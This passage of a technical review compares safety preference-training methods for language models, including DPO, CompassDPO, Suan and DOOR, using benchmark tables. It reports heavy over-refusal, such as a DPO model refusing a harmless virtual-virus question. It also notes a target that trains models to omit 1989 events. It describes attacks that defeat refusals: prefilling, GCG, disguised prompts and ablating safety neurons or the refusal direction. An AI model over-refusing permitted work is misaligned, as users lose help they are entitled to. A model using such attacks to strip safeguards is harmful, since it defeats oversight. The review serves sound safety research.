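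B-DPO is also in tension with the work on displacement, because its loss would penalise a falling refusal even less than DPO's does. On harmful prompts, the models generally understood the safe response better, so B-DPO lowers that response's weight and pushes harder against the harmful one. With weights of 0.52 on the refusal and 1.48 on the harmful answer, the pair in which the refusal falls to −30 and the harmful answer to −37 has a weighted margin of 2.7 instead of 1.2. The benchmark results suggest that this didn't do serious damage here, perhaps because every harmful prompt in the training data had one safe and one unsafe response.

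### Limiting the influence of individual pairs

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of drift. In a long DPO run on Pythia-2.8B, a small share of the preference pairs came to dominate each update, while the model got no better at separating held-out pairs. Some dominant pairs are hard but correctly labelled, and others are mislabelled.

CompassDPO changes the loss in two ways. First, after 30% of training, it mixes in the loss for the opposite label on a few of the pairs whose margin is strongly negative, meaning the policy has moved against the label. If the margin is −2, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.88, and an equal mixture reduces the net push to 0.38. Second, it shrinks the largest losses in each batch towards a threshold, so that hard pairs still contribute but don't dominate the batch.

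Liu and colleagues trained four models on the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested them on four outside sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two automatic judges. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that also reduces sensitivity to unreliable pairs.

| Model | Before | DPO | IPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 52.3% | 41.2% | 42.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
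| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3% | 22.9% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

CompassDPO was far safer than DPO but only slightly safer than Dr. DPO on three of the four models. IPO's limit on the margin made little difference. Every method used the same learning rate and one pass over the data, so DPO might have done better with settings tuned for it.

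Liu and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels for Pythia and measured the attack success rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, as scored by one judge. The rate rose from 13.0% to 22.1% for CompassDPO and from 57.1% to 69.1% for DPO. CompassDPO with the reversed labels was still much safer than DPO with the original ones, so resistance to wrong labels is unlikely to explain all of CompassDPO's improvement over DPO, unless the original labels were very poor.

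The main risk is that the method favours the policy's preference over the annotator's label. If the policy strongly prefers a harmful answer after the warm-up period, the method can't distinguish the pair that should correct it from a labelling mistake. Liu and colleagues limit the mixing for this reason and found that too much of it hurt performance.

CompassDPO added almost no training time, but it refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO. A variant that removed the highest-loss pairs entirely was slightly safer still, but it refused more harmless prompts and did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation. This suggests that some of the removed pairs had helped the model learn when not to refuse.

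## What safety costs in helpfulness

The best-known drawback of safety training is that models refuse harmless requests, which XSTest and OR-Bench measure directly. Safety training can also make a model's answers to ordinary requests worse, and it can teach a model to give a bare refusal when it could have safely and usefully answered at least part of the request. These problems need separate measurements, because a model that rarely refuses harmless requests can still answer them badly or give unhelpful refusals to harmful ones.

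### How safety pairs produce these costs

Over-refusal starts with the kind of preference pairs that developers usually collect, which *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) describes formally. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response refuses and the dispreferred one complies. For a safe prompt, both responses comply and one is better. Refusals are therefore preferred in every pair where they appear, so the model gets no direct training signal that a refusal can be the worse answer.

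The habit of refusing then spreads to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks how strongly training on one prompt changes a model's behaviour on another, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only seem toxic and 25 ordinary ones. As the model learned to refuse toxic prompts, the influence between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed particularly high.

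Suppose training raises the log-odds of refusing a request to kill a person by 4, which takes the refusal rate from 20% to 93%. If four-fifths of that change carries over to a question about killing a Python process, its refusal rate rises from 2% to 33%. If only a tenth carries over to a request for a recipe, its refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%. An ordinary helpfulness test would miss nearly all of the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal, but PKU-SafeRLHF has few such prompts.

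Worse answers have a different cause from refusals. An update meant for harmful prompts also changes weights that the model uses for everything else, and lowering the probability of a dispreferred response may raise the probability of poor text. Counting refusals doesn't measure the resulting drop in quality. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the overall loss of helpfulness from safety training with the rise in refusals in several languages. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, refusals explain most of the loss. On XSTest and the rest of OR-Bench, refusals rise much less than the overall loss, so a substantial part of the loss must come from lower-quality answers.

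Safety training doesn't always worsen a model's responses to the questions it still answers. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, found that models refused more sensitive questions after training, but the answers they still gave were no less accurate. Those answers had an average accuracy score of 0.476 for base models, 0.637 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.634 after DPO. Factual accuracy may be harder to damage than completeness or usefulness.

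Bare refusals result from what the labels reward. A preference pair containing a refusal and a harmful answer doesn't show whether the refusal was a good one, and a safe-response rate counts "I can't help with that" as a complete success. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the responses to safe instructions and more than 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". The BeaverTails guidelines ranked explained refusals above bare ones, but this helps only if a dataset contains pairs with one of each.

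### Suan

*Suan*, by Oleksandr Cherednichenko and Roman Klypa, has the broadest comparison of how much helpfulness models lose when direct methods train them to be safe. They fine-tuned base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from eight families (Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo) on the Alpaca instructions. They then trained each model on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan.

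Cherednichenko and Klypa object that DPO gives a pair the same initial weight whether or not the model already prefers the safe response. They also argue that training rarely gets near the theoretical optimum, so the size and direction of each update matter more than the final solution. They therefore designed the updates first and worked out the loss afterwards:

loss = −ln σ(ln π(a) − ln π(b) + τ) + β · [R(a) + R(b)]

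where R(y) = ln cosh(½ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)))

Here a is the preferred response and b the dispreferred one. The first part of the loss trains the policy to make a more likely than b, and its effect weakens once a is more likely. Unlike DPO's loss, it compares the two responses under the current policy alone, without the reference model. Adding τ (tau) makes the effect weaken sooner, whereas SafeDPO subtracts its margin, which makes the effect last longer. The second part, the only one beta affects, is zero when a response is as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows as the response becomes more or less likely than that.

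In the earlier worked pair, the refusal starts with a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer with −15. If the two could move independently, Suan's two forces would balance at a definite point, whereas DPO has no such point. With τ at 1 and beta at 0.1, the values the researchers chose, the refusal would stop near −16.5 and the harmful answer near −18.5, making the refusal about 7 times as likely. With beta at 0.01, the refusal would be about 75 times as likely as the harmful answer. With beta at 1, the harmful answer would still be almost twice as likely as the refusal.

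The table averages the published results over the eight models. It also averages attack success over four sets of harmful prompts and quality over three sets of ordinary instructions. A judge model scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (hard) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
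| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |

DPO and SafeDPO removed most of the unsafe answers, but the resulting models refused harmless questions far more often and gave worse answers to ordinary ones. IPO kept the fine-tuned model's helpfulness but missed much of the possible gain in safety. Suan refused about as rarely as IPO, and its attack success rate was less than half of IPO's.

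Cherednichenko and Klypa's claim of "superior safety alignment" for Suan is true only of the overall balance between safety and helpfulness. DPO had a lower attack success rate than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test set, but Suan had less over-refusal in all 16 comparisons. On average, a developer who switches from DPO to Suan gets about 6 more unsafe answers per 100 harmful prompts and 18 to 28 fewer refusals per 100 harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

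One of those harmless prompts asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. A Mistral model trained with DPO called this illegal, then repeated most of its refusal word for word. The SafeDPO version replied that creating one isn't possible. The Suan version gave a plan that included expert advice and tests on an isolated virtual machine.

#### Changing beta

Cherednichenko and Klypa varied beta for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama 3.1. At a beta of 0.01, DPO's answers became so poor that its attack success rate was no longer meaningful. This beta is a tenth of the usual value, so the refusal in the worked pair must gain ten times as much log-probability relative to the harmful answer before DPO's updates shrink. The policy can therefore move very far from where it started.

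Each increase in beta brought the model trained with Suan closer to the reference model, but raising beta didn't reliably do this for DPO or SafeDPO. Suan also refused less and answered better than the other two methods at every beta tested. A developer who wants fewer false refusals can therefore adjust beta in Suan with some confidence about the result. In DPO, beta changes both how strong each update is and when it fades, so its effect on refusals is hard to predict.

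Likelihood displacement may account for part of the difference. When Gemma 2 was trained with DPO or SafeDPO, the preferred responses became much less likely, while Suan's penalty largely prevented this. The preferred responses are often refusals, but the DPO model refused too much even though they became less likely. It must have moved probability to other refusals, presumably shorter and more generic ones.

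#### How far to trust the comparison

The baselines used loss settings from their original papers, while Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ and beta for Suan. They chose τ by its results on Malicious Instruct, XSTest and AlpacaEval, which they also used in the final comparison. This probably gave Suan only a small advantage. On Llama 3.1, values of τ from 0.5 to 3 changed over-refusal on XSTest by 2.1 points, and DPO was 14 points worse than Suan on the same model.

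The learning rate is a more serious problem. All the methods used the same training recipe, with a peak rate of 0.0002 for small add-on layers. Li and colleagues at Bilibili used the same beta of 0.1 for DPO but a rate of 0.000001. Add-on layers generally need higher rates than full training, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rate 200 times as high could easily make an algorithm without a stopping point change the model too much.

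SafeDPO's results look more like lost ability than added caution. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, its models scored 2.01 on average, slightly below the base models' 2.07 before any fine-tuning. Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 33.2%, where guessing would score 25%. On a test of creative variety, SafeDPO's answers were the most varied but among the least useful. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, however, SafeDPO made the fine-tuned model more helpful.

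Over-refusal can also vary widely with the same loss. Kim and colleagues' DPO model, trained on harmlessness labels from the same dataset, over-refused on 4.0% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with an average of 25.3% in the Suan experiments. SafeDPO's rates were closer, at 12.4% and 17.7%. The models, labels and judges also differed, so the learning rate may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, DPO training on safety data doesn't always make a model refuse a quarter of safe questions that sound suspicious.

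Cherednichenko and Klypa did not test PPO, GRPO or Safe RLHF, and they leave reinforcement learning baselines to future work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether using a learned reward model would balance safety and helpfulness better than Suan does.

### How much safety data to use

The Suan experiments used only safety pairs for training after the initial fine-tuning. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with a much larger general dataset of about 260,000 examples, and trained chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families on the mixtures.

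The table gives the share of safe responses to 10,000 difficult prompts from the team's search app, and the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The last row adds the team's own method.

| Preference training | Llama 3 8B: safe responses | Llama 3 8B: general ability | Qwen2 7B: safe responses | Qwen2 7B: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.8% | 67.3 | 54.5% | 79.5 |
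| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 70.9% | 67.3 | 69.9% | 79.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 77.6% | 59.8 | 76.6% | 71.0 |
| Adaptive DPO, 14,000 selected safety examples | 90.2% | 67.9 | 90.8% | 80.4 |

The first 20,000 safety examples made both models much safer and left their general ability almost unchanged. The next 40,000 improved safety less than half as much and lowered general ability by about 8 points. Safety examples made up about 7% of the training mixture in the smaller run and 19% in the larger one. Scores also fell in subjects unrelated to safety, with Llama's score on school mathematics dropping from 82.2% to 72.7%. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the scores don't show whether the models lost ability or refused more often.

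Tan and colleagues explain the diminishing returns by dividing harmful prompts into three kinds. Some mention a dangerous item without bad intent, such as an innocent question about an obscure drug. Others express bad intent without naming anything prohibited, and the rest combine the two. Models learned to handle bad intent from about 3,000 examples, and more examples made little difference. Their safety on prompts with dangerous items kept improving slowly as the data grew, because handling those prompts requires knowledge of what each item is.

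The team illustrates this with acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, and acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that doesn't know the difference can learn to refuse questions about both, so it will look safe when asked about heroin but be useless to someone asking about the painkiller. More refusals in the training data would strengthen that habit without teaching the model the difference. Tan and colleagues instead let the model look up information and check its own draft, which raised the safe-response rate on prompts with dangerous items from 72.9% to 90.1%.

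The recommended mixture has 10,000 examples with dangerous items, 3,000 with bad intent and 1,000 with both. Ordinary DPO on this mixture made 75.3% of Qwen2's responses safe, nearly as many as with 60,000 examples, and kept its general ability score at 80.3. This is good evidence that developers can avoid much of the loss in helpfulness by choosing safety examples more carefully and using fewer of them.

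The rest of the gain in the last row came from changing the training updates. Adaptive DPO trains only on the better-scoring parts of preferred responses and the worse-scoring parts of dispreferred ones, rather than treating each whole response as good or bad. For example, the model might learn from a refused request for drug advice which word was dangerous, while ordinary DPO would also reinforce the apology around it.

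These figures may be unreliable because the paper's text and tables give different values for several safety scores, and one table gives identical results for two different reasoning tests. Tan and colleagues said they were concerned about over-refusal, but they didn't run XSTest or OR-Bench, so they measured it much less well than the loss of general ability.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

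A model can also become more helpful on sensitive requests if developers stop treating refusal as the ideal response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model to judge the user's intent and either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses on the response rather than the user's intent, and rewards the most helpful response that the safety policy allows.

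Yuan and colleagues give an example of why intent is a poor guide to when a model should refuse. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered fully when the request was phrased as a dry technical question but refused in one line when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Given the dry version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

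Training has the same two stages as deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning stage, the model now learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, and a minor one has something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and offering something useful in its place. Some invented scores for a dangerous request show the effect:

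| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| General answer with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Complete instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives complete instructions no reward, however helpful they are, and gives a bare refusal almost none. Adding the scores would give these two nearly equal rewards and rank the risky answer above the bare refusal. But multiplication doesn't impose a strict safety limit. If the risky answer had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.64, and training would favor it over the safe refusal with alternatives.

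OpenAI also changed the policy itself, which had required models to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether a response would make it materially easier to cause harm. For example, a model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms, but it must refuse to give even general information to a user who says they plan to hurt people.

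#### Results at OpenAI

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model that were meant to differ only in safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses, its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and higher by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful.

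In a separate test, people compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

It is hard to learn much about the training method by comparing o3 with GPT-5, because GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model. The small models give better evidence. Their automatic helpfulness scores partly reflect OpenAI's scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety information 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model that adds a suggestion to every refusal is bound to score higher. But the human reviewers, who didn't use that scale, also found the new responses more helpful.

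All the prompts concerned sensitive subjects, so the study doesn't show whether safe-completion training affects answers to ordinary questions. On 620 prompts about biological risks, including some harmless look-alikes, the small safe-completion model matched the other on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues don't give a separate over-refusal rate for the look-alikes.

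### Preference pairs with the same aim

In principle, safe-completion training doesn't require reinforcement learning, because any score that ranks responses can produce preference pairs. The invented scores above would give six pairs. One would rank the refusal with alternatives above the bare refusal, the comparison missing from typical safety data. DPO would keep the order of the scores but lose the sizes of the differences between them. SafeDPO's rule already orders two safe responses by helpfulness, so it can use some of this information if the dataset includes suitable pairs.

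Zhang and colleagues build preference pairs that favor responses that are both safe and helpful. They sample several responses from the current policy and score each with a reward model for helpfulness, r, and a cost model for harm, c, which gives safe responses scores below zero. The preferred response is the safe one with the lowest r × c. Suppose a bare refusal has r = 0.5 and c = −4, an explained refusal has r = 3 and c = −3, and a detailed answer that is only just safe has r = 5 and c = −0.5. The products are −2, −9 and −2.5, so the explained refusal is preferred. The researchers skip prompts for which every sampled response is unsafe, then train with DPO.

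They report that training on such targets made models safer without reducing their helpfulness. They also tried the idea in supervised fine-tuning, where they replaced hard refusals with more informative responses that analyse why a request is harmful. On AdvBench, the share of harmful responses fell from 49.3% to 28.8% for a Qwen2.5 model and from 23.9% to 10.5% for a Mistral model.

This method only partly matches OpenAI's. The preference pairs come from responses the model writes before DPO training, so a model that never offers a safe alternative would leave DPO without any examples of one to train on. OpenAI first fine-tunes its model to produce such responses, and a developer could do the same before DPO. Zhang and colleagues also use a general harm score, while OpenAI grades responses against a written policy for each type of request. None of these studies trains both methods on the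 same scores, so nobody has shown whether DPO loses much by using only which response scored higher. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift towards explanations and safer alternatives in both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which also suggests that developers can pursue this aim with more than one algorithm.

### Algorithm, data or target

Tan and colleagues came closest to directly testing how much of the loss in helpfulness is due to the algorithm. They trained Qwen2 on the same 14,000 safety examples with DPO, PPO and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the best of its own responses. They then repeated all three with their own method, which trains on selected parts of each response.

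| Algorithm | Safe responses | General ability | Safe responses, selected parts | General ability, selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.3% | 80.3 | 90.2% | 80.4 |
| PPO | 76.5% | 79.2 | 91.3% | 81.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.3% | 78.6 | 90.7% | 80.5 |

The choice between DPO and PPO changed both scores by only about a point, whereas tripling the safety data under DPO changed general ability by more than 8 points. This is evidence against the view that either type of algorithm inherently reduces general ability, but it is not conclusive because the paper contains inconsistencies and reports only one run per setting.

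The details of the loss still matter, since Suan and DPO trained on the same pairs but their over-refusal rates on OR-Bench differed by 28 points. The difference probably comes from when each method stops changing the model, so careful tuning or early stopping might narrow it. Changing the data and changing the loss affected answer quality by similar amounts. Training DPO on Anthropic's comparisons instead of PKU-SafeRLHF lowered the average AlpacaEval score from 3.93 to 3.45, while switching from DPO to Suan on PKU-SafeRLHF raised it from 3.93 to 4.37.

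Training data seems to be the main cause of over-refusal in ordinary practice, because it determines whether a model is ever trained on comparisons that rank a refusal below another response. It also determines which refusals the model learns. Bilibili's developers found that generic human-written refusals inflated their model's refusal rate. Developers can adjust both aspects of the data without changing the algorithm.

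Whether a model learns to give bare refusals depends mostly on the training target. If the annotators, the reward model or the written policy treat a flat refusal as perfect, the model will learn it under both DPO and PPO. The same is true of unhelpfulness that developers ask for. Tan and colleagues' examples of safe behaviour include not mentioning sensitive political events. Their sample answer to a question about Beijing in the 1980s covers economic reform, new roads and a cultural revival, but leaves out the events of 1989. About a fifth of their prompts with dangerous items concern ideology and politics. A model that learns this target scores as safer each time it withholds such history, and a better algorithm would only make it do so more reliably.

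## Whether the safety holds under attack and further training

Attacks and further training can make a model respond unsafely even if it first learned the right target. People who want a harmful answer can disguise their requests, and anyone who downloads an open model can alter its weights. Businesses fine-tune models on their own data, and whoever supplies the preference labels can corrupt them. DPO's attack success rate of 6.1% in the Suan experiments was measured on models right after training, so it doesn't show how well their safety would survive later changes.

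Most of the studies below use DPO and have no reward-model RLHF policy for comparison. Any weakness found in them may therefore affect safety training in general, not just training on preference pairs.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Each token depends on those before it, which is also why a response that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

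Suppose a model starts with a refusal 99% of the time, but stops only 10% of the time once it has started to comply. An ordinary harmful prompt then gets a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, while an attacker who can make the model start complying gets one 90% of the time.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the log-probability of the whole response. In the worked pair, the loss is the same whether the fall in the harmful answer's log-probability comes entirely from the first token or is spread across all the tokens. In the first case, the rest of the answer is as likely as before once the first token is in place.

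PPO could have the same problem. A policy that nearly always opens with a refusal scores well, and it then writes so few half-finished harmful answers that the reward model has almost none to penalize. Zhang and colleagues, citing Qi's group, note that the same stereotyped refusals occur in models trained with a reward. Shallow refusal therefore isn't unique to DPO, though this doesn't show which method is more prone to it.

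### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient makes it a weak way to teach refusal. DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, so it stops raising the refusal's probability once its margin over the harmful answer is large, even if the margin grew mostly because the harmful answer became very unlikely.

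With beta at 0.1, the worked pair still has a weight of 0.23. With beta at 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the margin is 6 and the weight is about 0.002. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, although the refusal's log-probability has risen only from −20 to −18. The researchers also warn of likelihood displacement.

Their replacement, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), trains refusal and unlearning with separate terms:

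loss = −ln π(a | prompt and opening of b) − (2/β) · ln σ(−β · ln(π(b) / π₀(b)))

Here a is the refusal and b is the harmful answer. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model learns to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer, which varies randomly in length. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, which is meant to make the model unlearn the content.

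The refusal term keeps its full weight however unlikely the harmful answer becomes, and its gradient shrinks only as the refusal becomes nearly certain. The unlearning term loses weight as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With beta at 0.5, its weight falls from 1 to about 0.01 once the harmful answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, which helps keep the training from damaging the model. Zhao and colleagues also mix in ordinary instructions to preserve general ability.

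A weighted version, W-DOOR, emphasizes tokens that turn a response toward refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a safety-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power of one-fifth, so a token that safety training made 32 times as likely counts double. The safety-trained model can be one trained with DPO.

The table gives success rates for three kinds of attack. GCG uses machine-chosen tokens. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works towards the harmful request over a conversation. All four methods in the table used harmful openings during training.

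| Training | Llama-3-8B: prefilling | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: multi-turn | Gemma-2-2B: prefilling | Gemma-2-2B: GCG | Gemma-2-2B: multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |
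| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% |

Training the model to refuse after a harmful opening provided most of the protection against prefilling. This supervised fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate on Llama from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding unlearning lowered it only slightly further, to 5.5%. Unlearning helped more against GCG than against prefilling. None of the methods gave Llama much protection against multi-turn attacks, and on Gemma, DPO protected against them better than DOOR did.

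DPO and supervised fine-tuning both used harmful openings in training, so DPO's poor result on prefilling is some evidence that the loss matters as well as the data. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while fine-tuning changed later ones more evenly. DPO also made the training refusals less likely after a harmful opening than they were in the original model. But DPO was run with a beta of 0.5, which makes its updates fade early. The 0.1 that most researchers use might have taught refusal better, at some risk to general ability. The comparison didn't include a PPO model, so it doesn't show whether a learned reward would have produced deeper refusals.

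A later test by another team found a smaller benefit. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) applied W-DOOR to Gemma-2-2B and tried ten ways of disguising harmful requests, such as role play and false claims of authority. Average attack success fell only from 41.6% to 35.4%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 9%. They were promoting a rival method, but they used the training settings published by W-DOOR's developers. Learning to recover from a harmful opening may not help much when the model fails to recognise the request as harmful.

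The two teams' over-refusal figures don't match. Zhao and colleagues report XSTest refusal rates of 40% to 46% for the models in the table, even before training. They may have included the benchmark's unsafe questions, which make up 44% of it. If so, a lower rate isn't necessarily better, and the figures can't show whether their method causes over-refusal.

### Training on reasons for refusing

Recognising a disguised request may take reasoning about what the user is really asking for. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first tested whether existing safety training draws on reasoning. They used simple classifiers to find the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most useful for telling true answers from false ones, then disabled the top 10% in the first 11 layers. The classifiers' accuracy at telling true answers from false ones fell to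 about chance, but their accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones stayed near 100%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on surface patterns. The experiment suggests that detecting openly harmful text takes little reasoning, since the classifiers could do it from the earliest layers. It is weaker evidence about what makes a model refuse, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

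Their remedy begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that work through a request step by step before answering. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response. Pairs of responses that differ enough in overall harm go into preference training.

Alignment-Weighted DPO computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and another for the final answer, and weights each loss by how much that part contributes to the difference in harm between the two responses. If their harm scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 3 points for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The weighting targets responses in which sound reasoning precedes an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning precedes a safe one. Such mismatches made up about 15% of the failures after fine-tuning.

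The table shows attack success on SORRY-Bench, averaged over plain requests and 20 kinds of disguise:

| Model | Safety fine-tuning | Safety fine-tuning with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

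The last two columns differ in more than the weighting, because the DPO models appear to have started from the version without reasoning. On the two newer Llama models, ordinary DPO had already reduced attack success to about 1%, leaving little room for improvement. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues trained with both losses on the same data and report that the weighted loss gave better safety and general knowledge. This test is better evidence for the weighting, but it covers only one model.

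Ordinary reasoning ability wasn't enough to make a model safe. Two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models scored well on general ability but much worse on safety than the models in the last column. Raising the learning rate fivefold on Llama-3.2-3B increased attack success from 0.6% to 6.9% and cut accuracy on MMLU from 48.5% to 26.1%, barely better than guessing.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model writes the pairs. When they trained the other three models on pairs written by Llama-2-7B, attack success was 1.9%, 1.7% and 3.1%, compared with 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.9% when each model trained on its own pairs. The borrowed pairs still worked well, though less well than self-generated ones. The study doesn't show whether PPO would gain as much from the same reasoning data, because the researchers didn't train an RLHF policy with a reward model.

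### Abilities that training leaves in place

A model that resists hostile prompts may still be able to produce what it refuses to write. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, a small early OpenAI model, before and after DPO. They trained a classifier to detect toxic language from the model's internal activity, then searched for weights that pointed in the same direction. They found sets of weights that make insults and obscenities more likely when the text activates them, and called these toxic vectors. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model was writing cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305.

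Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 with little effect on text quality. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but many tiny changes across the layers shifted the model's internal activity away from the regions that activate them. Training had bypassed the capacity for toxic output without removing it, and reactivating the vectors restored the toxic behaviour.

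The study covers offensive language in a small model that had never learned to refuse requests. It does not include a model trained with PPO, which might well leave the same vectors in place.

In later research on chat models, refusal seems to depend on a few components, whereas the changes that suppressed toxicity in GPT-2 were spread across the layers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite several studies in which disabling 1% to 5% of a model's neurons removed most of its refusals while leaving its general ability almost intact. In another, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity had a similar effect. Depending on so few components makes refusal easy to attack in any model whose weights are public.

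Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to spread refusal across more of the network. They identified the neurons most important for safety, then disabled more and more of them during DPO training so that the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. After training, they switched the neurons back on. They used a small training set of 1,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 harmless examples.

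The table shows results before and after this training. The first two attacks alter the model itself, and a judge scores the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average attack success rate across the ten kinds of disguised request.

| Model | Disabling safety neurons | Removing the refusal direction | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 to 0.23 | 0.80 to 0.08 | 41.6% to 13.2% |
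| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 to 0.11 | 0.75 to 0.05 | 48.3% to 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 to 0.33 | 0.57 to 0.30 | 53.1% to 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 to 0.13 | 0.70 to 0.09 | 68.8% to 27.2% |

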